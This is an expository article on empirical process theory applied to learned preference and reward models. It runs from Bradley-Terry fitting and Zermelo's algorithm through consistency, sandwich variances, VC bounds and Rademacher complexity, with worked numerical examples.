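# Empirical process theory and the statistical error of learned preference models

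## Learning a preference model from comparisons as an estimation problem

A preference model is a statistical model of which of two options a judge will choose. Analysts fit it to comparisons, such as which player won a match or which of two summaries a reader preferred. Fitting produces a set of scores, or a function that assigns them, such that higher-scoring options tend to win. Psychologists, sports statisticians and designers of recommendation systems have long used such models. More recently, developers of language models have used them to turn people's judgements into a training signal.

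Every learned preference model is fitted to a finite number of comparisons, and a second batch of the same size would produce a somewhat different model. Empirical process theory is the branch of mathematical statistics that studies the gap between sample averages and the expectations they approximate, for many functions at once. It bounds how far the fitted model can lie from the model that unlimited data would give.

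### From choices to probabilities

A comparison consists of a context x, two responses y and y′, and a choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots. The question was who South Africa's president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. A data set holds n such records, each with a context, a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻.

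People find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, but may still confidently pick the better of two. However, a single choice carries little information, and judges disagree with each other and with themselves, so the model of their choices has to be probabilistic.

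The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response has a positive strength, and a response of strength p beats one of strength q with probability p/(p + q). Write each strength as the exponential of a number r, the reward, and divide top and bottom by the winner's strength. This gives

P(y beats y′ in context x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

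If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This rule restricts how people may choose, as does the assumption that a response's reward does not depend on what it is compared with. With these restrictions, one can score a response by itself. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), where the responses are generated pictures, uses the model for this reason, since the fitted function can rate a picture without a second one for reference.

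Louis Thurstone, a psychologist, had proposed an alternative in 1927. In his account each response makes an impression that varies at random around its mean, following a normal distribution, and the judge picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. The winning probability is then Φ of the suitably scaled difference in means, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (With noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the same story yields the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.) After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them hardly matters for close contests. It matters more for lopsided ones. At a reward difference of 5 the weaker response wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry, and about once in 600 under the rescaled Thurstone curve. Bradley-Terry is the predominant choice today, according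 to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

Both formulas depend only on reward differences. Adding any function c(x) of the context to every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Comparisons within contexts therefore cannot determine c(x), however many are collected. If a fitted model gives 3 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a poem written in a different context, this does not imply that the tax answer is better. The true reward, written r∗ from here on, is defined only up to such a shift for each context.

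### The log loss, and the case of two items

To fit a reward function, one asks how surprising the observed choices are under it. The log loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge made:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss equals log 2, or 0.693, when the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.127 when the winner's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.127 when the winner's reward is lower by 2. Minimising the average loss over the data is maximum likelihood estimation, because it selects the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable.

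The smallest case has one context and two items. Suppose they meet 100 times and the first wins 73. With t for the reward difference, the average loss is

−0.73 log σ(t) − 0.27 log σ(−t),

and its slope in t works out to σ(t) − 0.73. The slope vanishes where the model's probability equals the observed frequency, at t = ln(73/27) = 0.99. The precision of this estimate depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The second derivative is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 per comparison, and the large-sample standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.197) = 0.23. A 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44, which in winning probabilities means from 63% to 81%. Halving that width would take 400 comparisons.

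The logarithm affects the estimate. Suppose we instead maximised the average probability of the observed choices. If the model gives the first item probability p of winning, that average is 0.73p + 0.27(1 − p) = 0.27 + 0.46p, which is largest at p = 1. The fitted model would then predict that the first item always wins, even though it lost 27 comparisons.

Estimates from lopsided records are less precise. With 99 wins in 100, the same formulas give a reward difference of 4.6 and a standard error of 1.0, more than four times as large as before, because σ is nearly flat at that difference. The curvature constant κ in later bounds measures this loss of precision. With 100 wins in 100, no finite estimate exists.

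### Reward models for language models

The two-item calculation works because the same pair is compared many times. LLM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, comes close to this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) counts 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models there, an average of about 200 per possible pair. In the data for training language models, by contrast, N responses enter only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward has to be a function of features that responses share, so that comparing two answers gives information about a third.

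The features come from a language model, which turns each prompt x and response y into a list φ(x, y) of d numbers, usually the model's internal state at the last token. A small added part (a "scalar head") maps this list to a single reward. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(x, y). The reward difference is w·[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)], so fitting w is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Even this version has many unknown weights, one per feature. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

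Some developers freeze the features and train only the head. *OR Else* (2026) describes a two-layer head of about one million parameters, trained on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with 8,000 preference pairs. With more than 100 parameters per comparison, comparing the number of parameters with the amount of data gives little assurance that the statistical error is small. More often, developers train the features too. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method trains a whole transformer with the log loss, using its output at the final token and labels from people, a prompted language model, or both.

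InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, established the usual procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the team replaced the last layer of a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters with a scalar output and trained the result on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Because adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the loss, they then shifted the rewards so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. This fixes one constant for the whole model, but the data still don't determine how c(x) varies from one prompt to the next. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward difference and labellers chose independently, this rate would correspond to an 84% chance of choosing the better response, or a reward difference of about 1.6. Real pairs surely mix near-ties with easy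 cases, so this is only a rough indication of how noisy the labels are.

Developers then use the fitted reward model as the objective for further training, adjusting the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. The reward model therefore has to score responses that no judge compared, and estimation error does harm when it makes these scores wrong.

### Risk, and three sources of error

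The average log loss over the n comparisons is the empirical risk of a reward function r, written Lₙ(r). The population risk L(r) is the expected loss on a fresh comparison from the same source. Theorists define this source by a sampling scheme. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes a scheme that draws a context from a fixed distribution, then a pair of responses given the context, then a winner with the Bradley-Terry probability.

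An M-estimator is an estimate that minimises or maximises the average of some function over the data. The reward function r̂ that minimises Lₙ over a chosen class is one, as is any maximum likelihood estimate. Ideally r̂ would minimise L, but nobody can compute L. The excess risk, L(r̂) − L(r∗), measures the loss from minimising Lₙ instead. For the log loss, it follows from a decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues that the excess risk is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, from the true choice probabilities to the fitted ones.

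Having too few comparisons is only one way to go wrong. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate three:

- Approximation error is the population risk of the best function in the class minus the lowest risk that any function could reach. More data does not reduce it.
- Statistical error comes from using Lₙ in place of L. A common measure of it is the largest gap |L(r) − Lₙ(r)| over the class.
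- Optimisation error is the amount by which the empirical risk of the function that training actually returns exceeds the minimum.

The excess risk over the best possible function is at most the approximation error, plus twice that largest gap, plus the optimisation error. The factor of two appears because the sampling gap enters once at the fitted function and once at the function it is compared with. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the largest gap, so a class can be too small or too large.

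*Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) cites Bousquet and Bottou (2008) for the point that the third term lets the theory cover approximate optimisation. This matters for reward models because they are usually not trained to convergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting, and a network after one pass may be far from the minimum of its empirical risk. A theorem about the exact minimiser r̂ therefore describes a different function from the trained reward model, and how much the two differ depends on the training run.

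### The basic inequality

Most of the theory starts from a short piece of algebra, which van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, proves in four lines. Suppose the class contains r∗. Add and subtract the empirical risks of r̂ and r∗:

L(r̂) − L(r∗) = [L(r̂) − Lₙ(r̂)] + [Lₙ(r̂) − Lₙ(r∗)] + [Lₙ(r∗) − L(r∗)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since r̂ has the smallest empirical risk in the class and r∗ is a member of it. Drop that bracket. With Gₙ(r) for the gap Lₙ(r) − L(r), what remains is

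L(r̂) − L(r∗) ≤ Gₙ(r∗) − Gₙ(r̂).

The gap Gₙ, viewed as a random function of r, is the empirical process. So the excess risk is at most the difference between the values of this process at the truth and at the estimate. The argument uses no probability theory and no property of the log loss. If training stops early, the inequality still holds with the optimisation error added to the right-hand side.

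We can check the inequality on the two items. Suppose the first item's true winning probability is 0.70, so that the true reward difference is 0.85, and the sample again shows 73 wins. The population risk is 0.6131 at the estimate and 0.6109 at the truth, an excess of 0.0022. The empirical risks are 0.5833 and 0.5854, so the sampling gap is −0.0298 at the estimate and −0.0254 at the truth. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore 0.0044, twice the excess risk, and the difference between the two sides is exactly the bracket that the proof dropped. Each gap alone is more than ten times the excess risk, but the gaps nearly cancel when subtracted because the two models are close together and the larger-than-expected number of wins lowers both empirical risks by similar amounts.

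We still need to bound the right-hand side. For a reward function r fixed before anyone sees the data, Gₙ(r) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it converges to zero by the law of large numbers, and its typical size is a constant divided by √n. This argument applies to r∗ but not to r̂, because r̂ depends on the sample. Van der Laan distinguishes the randomness of the average from the randomness of the function that goes into it.

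For an extreme example, suppose the class contains every reward function with values between 0 and 5, and each response appears in only one comparison. One minimiser of the empirical risk assigns 5 to each winner in the sample and 0 to every other response. Its average loss on the sample is 0.007. On a pair of unseen responses it assigns 0 to both, so its loss is 0.693, no better than a coin toss. The gap is the same after a hundred comparisons as after a million. The law of large numbers holds for each fixed function in the class, but the sample size it requires differs between functions, and the minimiser is one for which the sample is still too small. The remedy is a uniform bound, which controls Gₙ over all candidate functions at once but gets looser as the class gets richer.

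These bounds, and the guarantees people derive from them, depend on four assumptions. Realisability means that r∗ belongs to the class, but Pukdee and colleagues stress that real preferences may not follow a Bradley-Terry model at all. Boundedness means that the rewards of any two responses differ by at most some R; in the linear setting of Zhu and colleagues, features of length at most L and weights of length at most B give R = 2LB. Independence means that each comparison is a separate draw. This fails when, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a labeller ranks four to nine responses at a sitting, which produces between 6 and 36 strongly correlated comparisons. Coverage means that the compared pairs are informative about the responses on which developers will later use the reward. It is needed because the population risk measures error only on the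 distribution that the compared pairs come from.

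## Scores for a fixed list of items, 1929 to 1999

The theory of these estimates began with the ranking of chess players. Counting wins ranks players fairly when everyone plays everyone else equally often, but not when some have met weaker opponents than others. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player i a strength sᵢ and in effect fitted the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, 23 years before Bradley and Terry.

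Few statisticians noticed Zermelo's paper. *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001) credits two mathematicians, John Moon and Leo Moser, with drawing attention to it in the mid-1960s. By then Bradley and Terry had independently rediscovered both the model and Zermelo's algorithm for fitting it, according to Mark Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*.

The algorithm comes from setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero. At the maximum, each player's number of wins wᵢ equals the number that the fitted strengths predict. If i and j played mᵢⱼ games, then

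wᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

Solving for the sᵢ in the numerator gives the update sᵢ ← wᵢ / Σⱼ [mᵢⱼ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)], which Zermelo repeated until the strengths converged.

An item with fewer wins can have a higher fitted strength than one with more. Yan, Yang and Xu (2012), in *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, fitted the model to American football's 2009 NFL season, in which each team played 16 games against only 13 of the 31 other teams. The New York Jets won 56% of their games and the Cincinnati Bengals won 62.5%, but the Jets' fitted strength was slightly higher because they had faced a harder schedule.

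In a small example, A plays B and C ten times each and loses once to each, while B and C split ten games evenly. If all three strengths start equal and are updated at the same time, the ratio of A's strength to B's goes from 1 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.6, and approaches 9, a reward difference of ln 9 = 2.2. Each pass closes a quarter of the remaining distance. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, study a variant by Newman that is usually much faster. They show that the gain depends on updating the items one after another, since the variant may never converge if all are updated at once. In this example, the variant reaches the ratio of 9 in a single pass if A is updated first.

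### When no finite estimate exists

Now suppose A wins all 20 of its games. If A's reward exceeds the other two by t, its games contribute 20 log(1 + exp(−t)) to the total loss. This is 2.5 at t = 2, 0.13 at t = 5 and 0.0009 at t = 10. The loss keeps falling as t grows, so no finite t minimizes it.

A computer running Zermelo's rule would still print a score for A, but the score would depend on when the program stopped. In this example the ratio of A's strength to B's starts at 1 and grows by exactly 3 at every pass, so A's lead in reward is 5.7 after 100 passes and 8.0 after 1,000.

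Lester Ford gave a condition for avoiding this in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper or of Bradley and Terry's. However the items are split into two non-empty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other. Han and colleagues state that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a finite, unique estimate (up to a common factor in the strengths).

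A is undefeated, which violates the condition because no item in the group {B, C} has beaten it. One loss to either opponent would fix this. If B had beaten A once, C would also be linked to A through C's wins over B.

Zermelo had gone further than Ford by dividing a tournament into "prime" groups, each of which satisfies the condition internally. He showed that where the groups can be put in order, the ratio of strengths between a dominated group and the group above it goes to 0. The scores within each group still have a finite estimate. In the example, B and C are equally strong, and the data put no upper limit on A's lead over them. Glickman recommends another remedy, putting a prior distribution on the strengths, which keeps every score finite but makes A's lead depend partly on the prior.

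Failures of Ford's condition aren't rare in small samples. An item with a 90% chance of winning each game goes undefeated through 20 games 12% of the time. In language model data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so every winner is undefeated and the condition fails. If each response had its own score, the estimated scores would all diverge to infinity.

### Wald's argument for consistency

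An estimate is consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow. Abraham Wald proved in 1949 that maximum likelihood estimates are consistent under fairly general assumptions. *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (Wellner, 2001) gives a version of the proof, which applies to item scores as follows.

Any candidate list of scores θ that is at least some small fixed distance from the true list θ∗ has a higher population risk than θ∗. For two items with a true winning probability of 0.70, every candidate whose reward difference is off by 0.5 or more has a population risk at least 0.024 above the minimum. By the law of large numbers, any one such candidate will eventually have a higher average loss on the sample than θ∗, but this doesn't yet rule out infinitely many candidates at once.

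Wald grouped the distant candidates into small balls. For each comparison, he took the lowest loss that any candidate in a ball achieves. If the ball is small enough, the expected value of this lowest loss still exceeds the risk of θ∗. When finitely many balls cover all the distant candidates, the law of large numbers has to hold for only finitely many averages. From some sample size onwards, every distant candidate has a higher empirical risk than θ∗, so the minimiser lies within the chosen distance of θ∗.

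The proof needs several assumptions:

- Different candidates must give different choice probabilities. For a list of items this means fixing the sum of the scores, say at zero, and making sure that the compared pairs link all the items together.
- The set of candidates must be compact, which for lists of scores means closed and bounded. This is what allows finitely many balls to cover it.
- The likelihood of each observation must be upper semicontinuous in θ, so that candidates very close to θ can't have a much higher likelihood than θ itself.
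- Some function with a finite expectation must bound the log-likelihood ratio between any candidate and the truth from above. If reward differences are at most R, the constant log(1 + exp(R)) will do, which is about 5.007 for R = 5.

There is also a technical condition on measurability. For the Bradley-Terry model, the only real restriction is that the scores must be bounded. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences' article *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) remarks that compactness often fails in practice. Without a bound on the scores, an undefeated item has no finite maximum likelihood score. With a fixed list of items, this problem goes away as the data grow, since the item with a 90% chance of winning each game has less than one chance in a billion of winning 200 in a row.

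### M-estimators and the sandwich variance

Consistency gives no rate of convergence. Statisticians turned to a broader class of estimates to get one and to drop the assumption that the model is correct. In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber studied estimates of the centre of a distribution that minimise a sum of penalties, one for each observation's distance from the estimate. The estimate is the mean if the penalty is the squared distance, and the median if it is the absolute distance. If the penalty is minus the log of the density, the result is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is where the name M-estimator comes from.

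Huber wanted estimates that a few gross errors could not ruin. He preferred a penalty that was quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones, which limited the influence of any single observation. The Bradley-Terry log loss is similar in that its slope in the reward difference is never steeper than 1, however badly the model predicted the choice.

In 1967 Huber turned to maximum likelihood estimates whose model may be wrong. The size of their error comes from a short calculation. At the estimate θ̂, the gradient of the empirical risk is zero. Expanding that gradient around θ∗, which now stands for the minimiser of the population risk, gives

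0 ≈ gₙ + A(θ̂ − θ∗), and so θ̂ − θ∗ ≈ −A⁻¹gₙ.

Here gₙ is the average gradient of the loss at θ∗ over the n comparisons, and A is the expected matrix of second derivatives. The individual gradients are independent with mean zero. Write B for their covariance matrix. By the central limit theorem √n·gₙ is approximately normal with covariance B, and therefore

√n(θ̂ − θ∗) → Normal(0, A⁻¹BA⁻¹).

The covariance is called the sandwich because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. A measures how sharply the risk curves around its minimum, and B measures how noisy the gradients are.

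In the Bradley-Terry model each comparison has a vector z, with +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. (One score has to be fixed first, or A has no inverse.) Let p be the true probability that the first item wins and σ the probability under θ∗. Then

A = E[σ(1 − σ)zzᵀ] and B = E[(p(1 − p) + (p − σ)²)zzᵀ].

If the model is right, p equals σ for every pair, so B equals A and the sandwich simplifies to A⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. The Fisher information is the standard measure of how much can be learned about the parameters from one observation. For the two items with a 73–27 record, A⁻¹ gives the standard error of 0.23 found earlier. If the model is wrong, A and B generally differ, and a standard error based on A⁻¹ alone can be too small or too large.

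The two matrices can also differ because of how the analyst records the data. In a footnote, Zermelo implied that draws could be handled by doubling every result and counting a draw as one win and one loss. Glickman points out that this makes the standard errors too small, because the sample appears twice as large as it is. With 73 wins, 27 losses and no draws, a program that treats the 200 entries as independent would report a standard error of 0.16. A sandwich computed game by game corrects this, because doubling multiplies the curvature per game by 2 and the variance of the gradient by 4, which leaves A⁻¹BA⁻¹ unchanged.

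The normal limit requires more smoothness than Wald's theorem does. The conditions in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences, which go back to Harald Cramér, include three derivatives of the density, an invertible information matrix, and a number of parameters that stays fixed. For item scores, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits Otto Dykstra with proving consistency and asymptotic normality in 1960, as the number of comparisons between every pair goes to infinity.

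### Letting the list grow

Many real lists are long, and most pairs of items on them are compared only a few times. Each new item also adds a parameter, which can make maximum likelihood estimates converge to the wrong values. In the Neyman-Scott problem, an analyst measures each of many objects twice, and each object has its own unknown mean. As the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the measurement variance converges to half its true value.

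Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that the Bradley-Terry model can avoid this. In their setting, N items all play each other the same fixed number of times, and N goes to infinity. Each new item adds one parameter, but it also plays every item already on the list, so the information about every item keeps growing. Suppose 100 equally strong items play each other once. Each plays 99 games, and each game contributes 0.25 to the information about its score. Simons and Yao's approximation to the inverse information matrix gives the difference between two scores a variance of about 1/24.75 + 1/24.75, or a standard error of 0.28, which is about what 50 games between those two items alone would give.

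The result requires that the items' strengths not be too unequal. Let M be the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, or exp(R) in terms of rewards. The estimates are consistent, uniformly over all items, if M grows more slowly than √(N/log N). The proof that Yan and colleagues give for a more general version explains this condition. If 100 items play each other once, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, implies that every item's win total is within about 21 of its expected value, except with a probability of about 2%. Converting errors in win totals into errors in strengths introduces a factor of M, because games between very unequal items provide little information about their strengths. The relative error of the strengths is then of order M√(log N/N), which tends to zero exactly when the condition holds.

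Asymptotic normality requires M to grow more slowly than N^(1/10)/(log N)^(1/5). This is a severe restriction, since the expression is only 2.35 for a million items, and at that ratio the strongest item beats the weakest just 70% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because a limit condition doesn't set a cutoff at any particular N, but real leagues are far more unequal. In the fitted NFL strengths, the best team is 228 times as strong as the worst, while √(N/log N) is about 3 for 32 teams.

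Yan and colleagues also simulated lists on which each item meets about half of the others once. With 32 items of equal strength, Ford's condition failed in 0.2% of runs, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time. When the strongest item was 31 times as strong as the weakest, the intervals contained the true value in only 48.5% of runs. Most of that drop comes from the 48.7% of runs in which Ford's condition failed and no estimate existed. In the remaining runs, about 94.5% of the intervals contained the true value, so the normal approximation worked well whenever an estimate existed.

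### Limits without a sample size

None of these theorems bounds the error for a given number of comparisons, n. "Not much can be said about the small sample properties of MLEs", according to the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, if one of two items has a true winning probability of 0.9, the limit theorem gives the estimated reward difference a variance of 11.1/n. The actual variance is infinite at every n, because the estimate is infinite if one item wins every game, which is possible at any n. With 20 comparisons, the chance of this is 12%. The theorem is still correct because it describes the distribution in the limit, where that chance shrinks to zero. Researchers derived explicit finite-sample bounds for lists of items later, mostly from 2012 onwards.

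A second difficulty is that the sandwich formula assumes a fixed number of features d as n grows, whereas developers use larger reward models as they collect more data. Suppose a linear reward with 12,288 features, as many as in the largest GPT-3, is fit to 8,000 comparisons. Unless the feature differences are linearly dependent, some choice of weights ranks every winner above its loser. Scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so the estimate grows without bound, as an undefeated player's score does. Simons and Yao let the number of parameters grow, but their proof relies on a tournament in which N items play about N²/2 games or more.

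Wald's proof comes closest to a usable bound. It reduces infinitely many candidates to finitely many balls, and one can calculate how large a sample is enough for a finite number of averages. However, the proof does not give the number of balls or the rate at which each average converges.

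## Bounding the error over all candidate models at once, from 1971

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, supplies the rate of convergence that Wald's proof left out. Suppose reward differences lie between −4 and 4, so that R = 4. The log loss on a comparison then lies between 0.018 and 4.018, a range of exactly 4. For a reward function r fixed before anyone sees the data,

P(|Lₙ(r) − L(r)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/R²).

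With 10,000 comparisons, the sample average is within 0.054 of the population risk with probability at least 95%.

*RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classification with rare classes, gives the key step of the proof. Let V be the loss on one comparison minus its expected value, and let R be the width of V's range. The exponential function is convex, so it lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends of that range, and a short calculation then gives E exp(λV) ≤ exp(λ²R²/8) for every λ. Because the n comparisons are independent, their factors multiply. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the average of V exceeds t by exp(nλ²R²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t/R². The argument assumes independent comparisons and a bounded loss, but not that the Bradley-Terry model is right.

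For N candidates, we add up their chances of failure. This is the union bound, and it replaces 2 with 2N in Hoeffding's inequality. All the averages are then within

R √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

of their expectations with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% this is 0.092 for a thousand candidates and 0.118 for a million. The fitted function r̂ is one of the N, so the bound covers it however the data selected it. The excess risk is at most twice the largest gap, or 0.24 for a million candidates.

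Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, describe an earlier computer-checked proof of this bound for finitely many models, which Bagnall and Stewart used in 2019 to certify small neural networks. In principle the bound covers every model on a digital computer, because each has a finite number of possible settings. A linear reward with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each has 2^65,536. The natural logarithm of that number is about 45,000, so with 10,000 comparisons the bound on the gap is 6.0, although the loss only has a range of 4. The union bound is this loose because it counts two nearly identical models as two separate chances to fail.

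### Counting patterns instead of models

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a way to count only the differences that a sample can reveal. They had a draft of the results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968. Their theorem concerns events. For preferences, the natural event is that a reward function misranks a comparison by scoring the loser at least as high as the winner. The probability of that event is the function's error rate.

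A class may contain infinitely many functions, but on r comparisons it can produce at most 2^r different patterns of right and wrong rankings. The growth function m(r) is the largest number of patterns the class can produce on any r comparisons. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r or is at most r^k + 1, where k is the smallest sample size for which m(k) is less than 2^k. The largest r with m(r) = 2^r later became known as the VC dimension. It equals d for linear rewards with d features.

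Counting patterns doesn't help immediately, because the true error rate depends on the whole population and not just on the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore imagined a second sample of the same size. If some function's error rate on the first sample is more than ε from the truth, then with probability at least one half its error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. Now only 2n comparisons matter, and functions with the same pattern on all of them are interchangeable. For any one pattern, a random division of the 2n comparisons into halves produces such a difference with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8). Putting these together, for n ≥ 2/ε²,

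P(some error rate is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

A linear reward with ten features can produce at most about 3 × 10³⁶ of the 10^6,020 conceivable patterns on 20,000 comparisons. At n = 10,000, the inequality guarantees with probability 95% that every sample error rate is within 0.27 of its true value. With 100 features the margin is 0.71, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate.

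Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected log₂ of the number of patterns on the sample, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. The class of all reward functions with values between 0 and 5 fails this test. When each response appears only once in the sample, the class can memorise the sample or misrank any subset of the comparisons, so the ratio is 1 at every n.

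### Random signs

The 1971 inequality applies to error rates, but developers of reward models minimise the log loss. The bound also loosens with every added feature. The modern approach keeps the second sample but replaces the count of patterns with an average over random signs.

Write ℓᵢ(r) for the loss of r on comparison i, and let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The symmetrisation inequality is

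E supᵣ [L(r) − Lₙ(r)] ≤ 2 E supᵣ (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ ℓᵢ(r),

where sup means the largest value over the class. To prove it, first replace L(r) with the average loss on an imaginary second sample (a "ghost sample"). This can only raise the left-hand side, since a maximum of expectations is at most the expectation of the maximum. Each comparison has the same distribution as its ghost, so we may toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, which puts a random sign on the difference between their losses. Finally, split the sum into its real half and its ghost half, which have the same expected maximum. That is where the 2 comes from. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) gives the proof both for this one-sided gap and for the absolute gap. The swap requires the comparisons to be independent and identically distributed.

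The expected maximum on the right, without the 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses. For any class F of functions f,

Radₙ(F) = E sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the i-th data point. It measures how well the class can fit pure noise. A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. The memorising class can give a reward difference of 5 wherever the sign is + and −5 wherever it is −, so its reward differences have complexity 5, at every sample size.

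Jiao and colleagues point out that symmetrisation involves an expectation over samples, but the usual tools for bounding the complexity work on any fixed sample. Once symmetrisation has introduced the random signs, we can fix the data and treat the signs as the only source of randomness.

### From losses to rewards

The class of losses is awkward to handle directly, and we would rather work with reward differences. Because the log loss changes by at most 1 per unit of reward difference, the contraction lemma gives

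Radₙ(losses) ≤ Radₙ(reward differences).

*Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) proves the lemma by treating one sign at a time. Hold all signs fixed except the last, and let u(r) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the last sign gives half the largest value, over pairs of reward functions r and r′, of

u(r) + u(r′) + ℓ(t) − ℓ(t′),

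where t and t′ are their reward differences on the last comparison. Replacing ℓ(t) − ℓ(t′) with |t − t′| can only increase this. And because r and r′ are free to trade places, the maximum stays the same if we drop the absolute value signs. What remains is the expression we would have had with the reward difference in place of the loss. Doing the same for each of the other signs completes the proof.

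The lemma requires only that the loss have a bounded slope. It would not give a useful constant for a loss that jumps, such as the number of misrankings.

### The linear class with 10,000 comparisons

Take the linear reward with R = 2LB, where L limits the length of the features and B that of the weights w. Let zᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's, a vector of length at most 2L. The largest correlation with the signs is then available in closed form:

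sup_w (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ w·zᵢ = (B/n) ‖Σᵢ εᵢzᵢ‖,

because the best w points in the direction of the signed sum. When we square the length of that sum and take expectations, all the cross terms εᵢεⱼ zᵢ·zⱼ vanish, which leaves Σᵢ‖zᵢ‖² ≤ 4L²n. The complexity is therefore at most B × 2L√n/n, or R/√n. For R = 4 and n = 10,000 this is 4/100 = 0.04.

In the basic inequality, L(r̂) − L(r∗) ≤ Gₙ(r∗) − Gₙ(r̂), the term Gₙ(r∗) has expected value zero. The other term, −Gₙ(r̂), is at most the largest value of L(r) − Lₙ(r) over the class. Symmetrisation and contraction bound the expectation of that largest value by 2 × 0.04, so the expected excess log loss is at most 0.08, compared with a loss of 0.693 for coin-flipping. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (2022) uses the same argument for general linear predictors and any loss with bounded slope.

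The 0.08 bound is weaker than it looks next to 0.693, because noise in the judgments keeps even the true model's loss above zero. If the better response won 84% of the time on every pair, the true model would have a loss of 0.44, which is 0.25 better than coin-flipping. The guarantee would allow the fitted model to lose about a third of that advantage.

The number of features appears nowhere. Even with 12,288 features and 8,000 comparisons, where the unrestricted estimate was infinite, the expected excess loss is at most 0.09 if the limit on the weights keeps reward differences within 4. The size of the weights has taken over the role of their number. (If the class doesn't contain r∗, the same bound holds relative to the best function in it.)

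The bound depends on how we measure size. If we instead limit the sum of the absolute weights and the largest single feature difference, again so that R = 4, Sonoda and colleagues give the bound R√(2 ln(2d)/n). This bound does depend on the number of features d, but only through its logarithm, and for 4,096 features it is 0.17 instead of 0.04.

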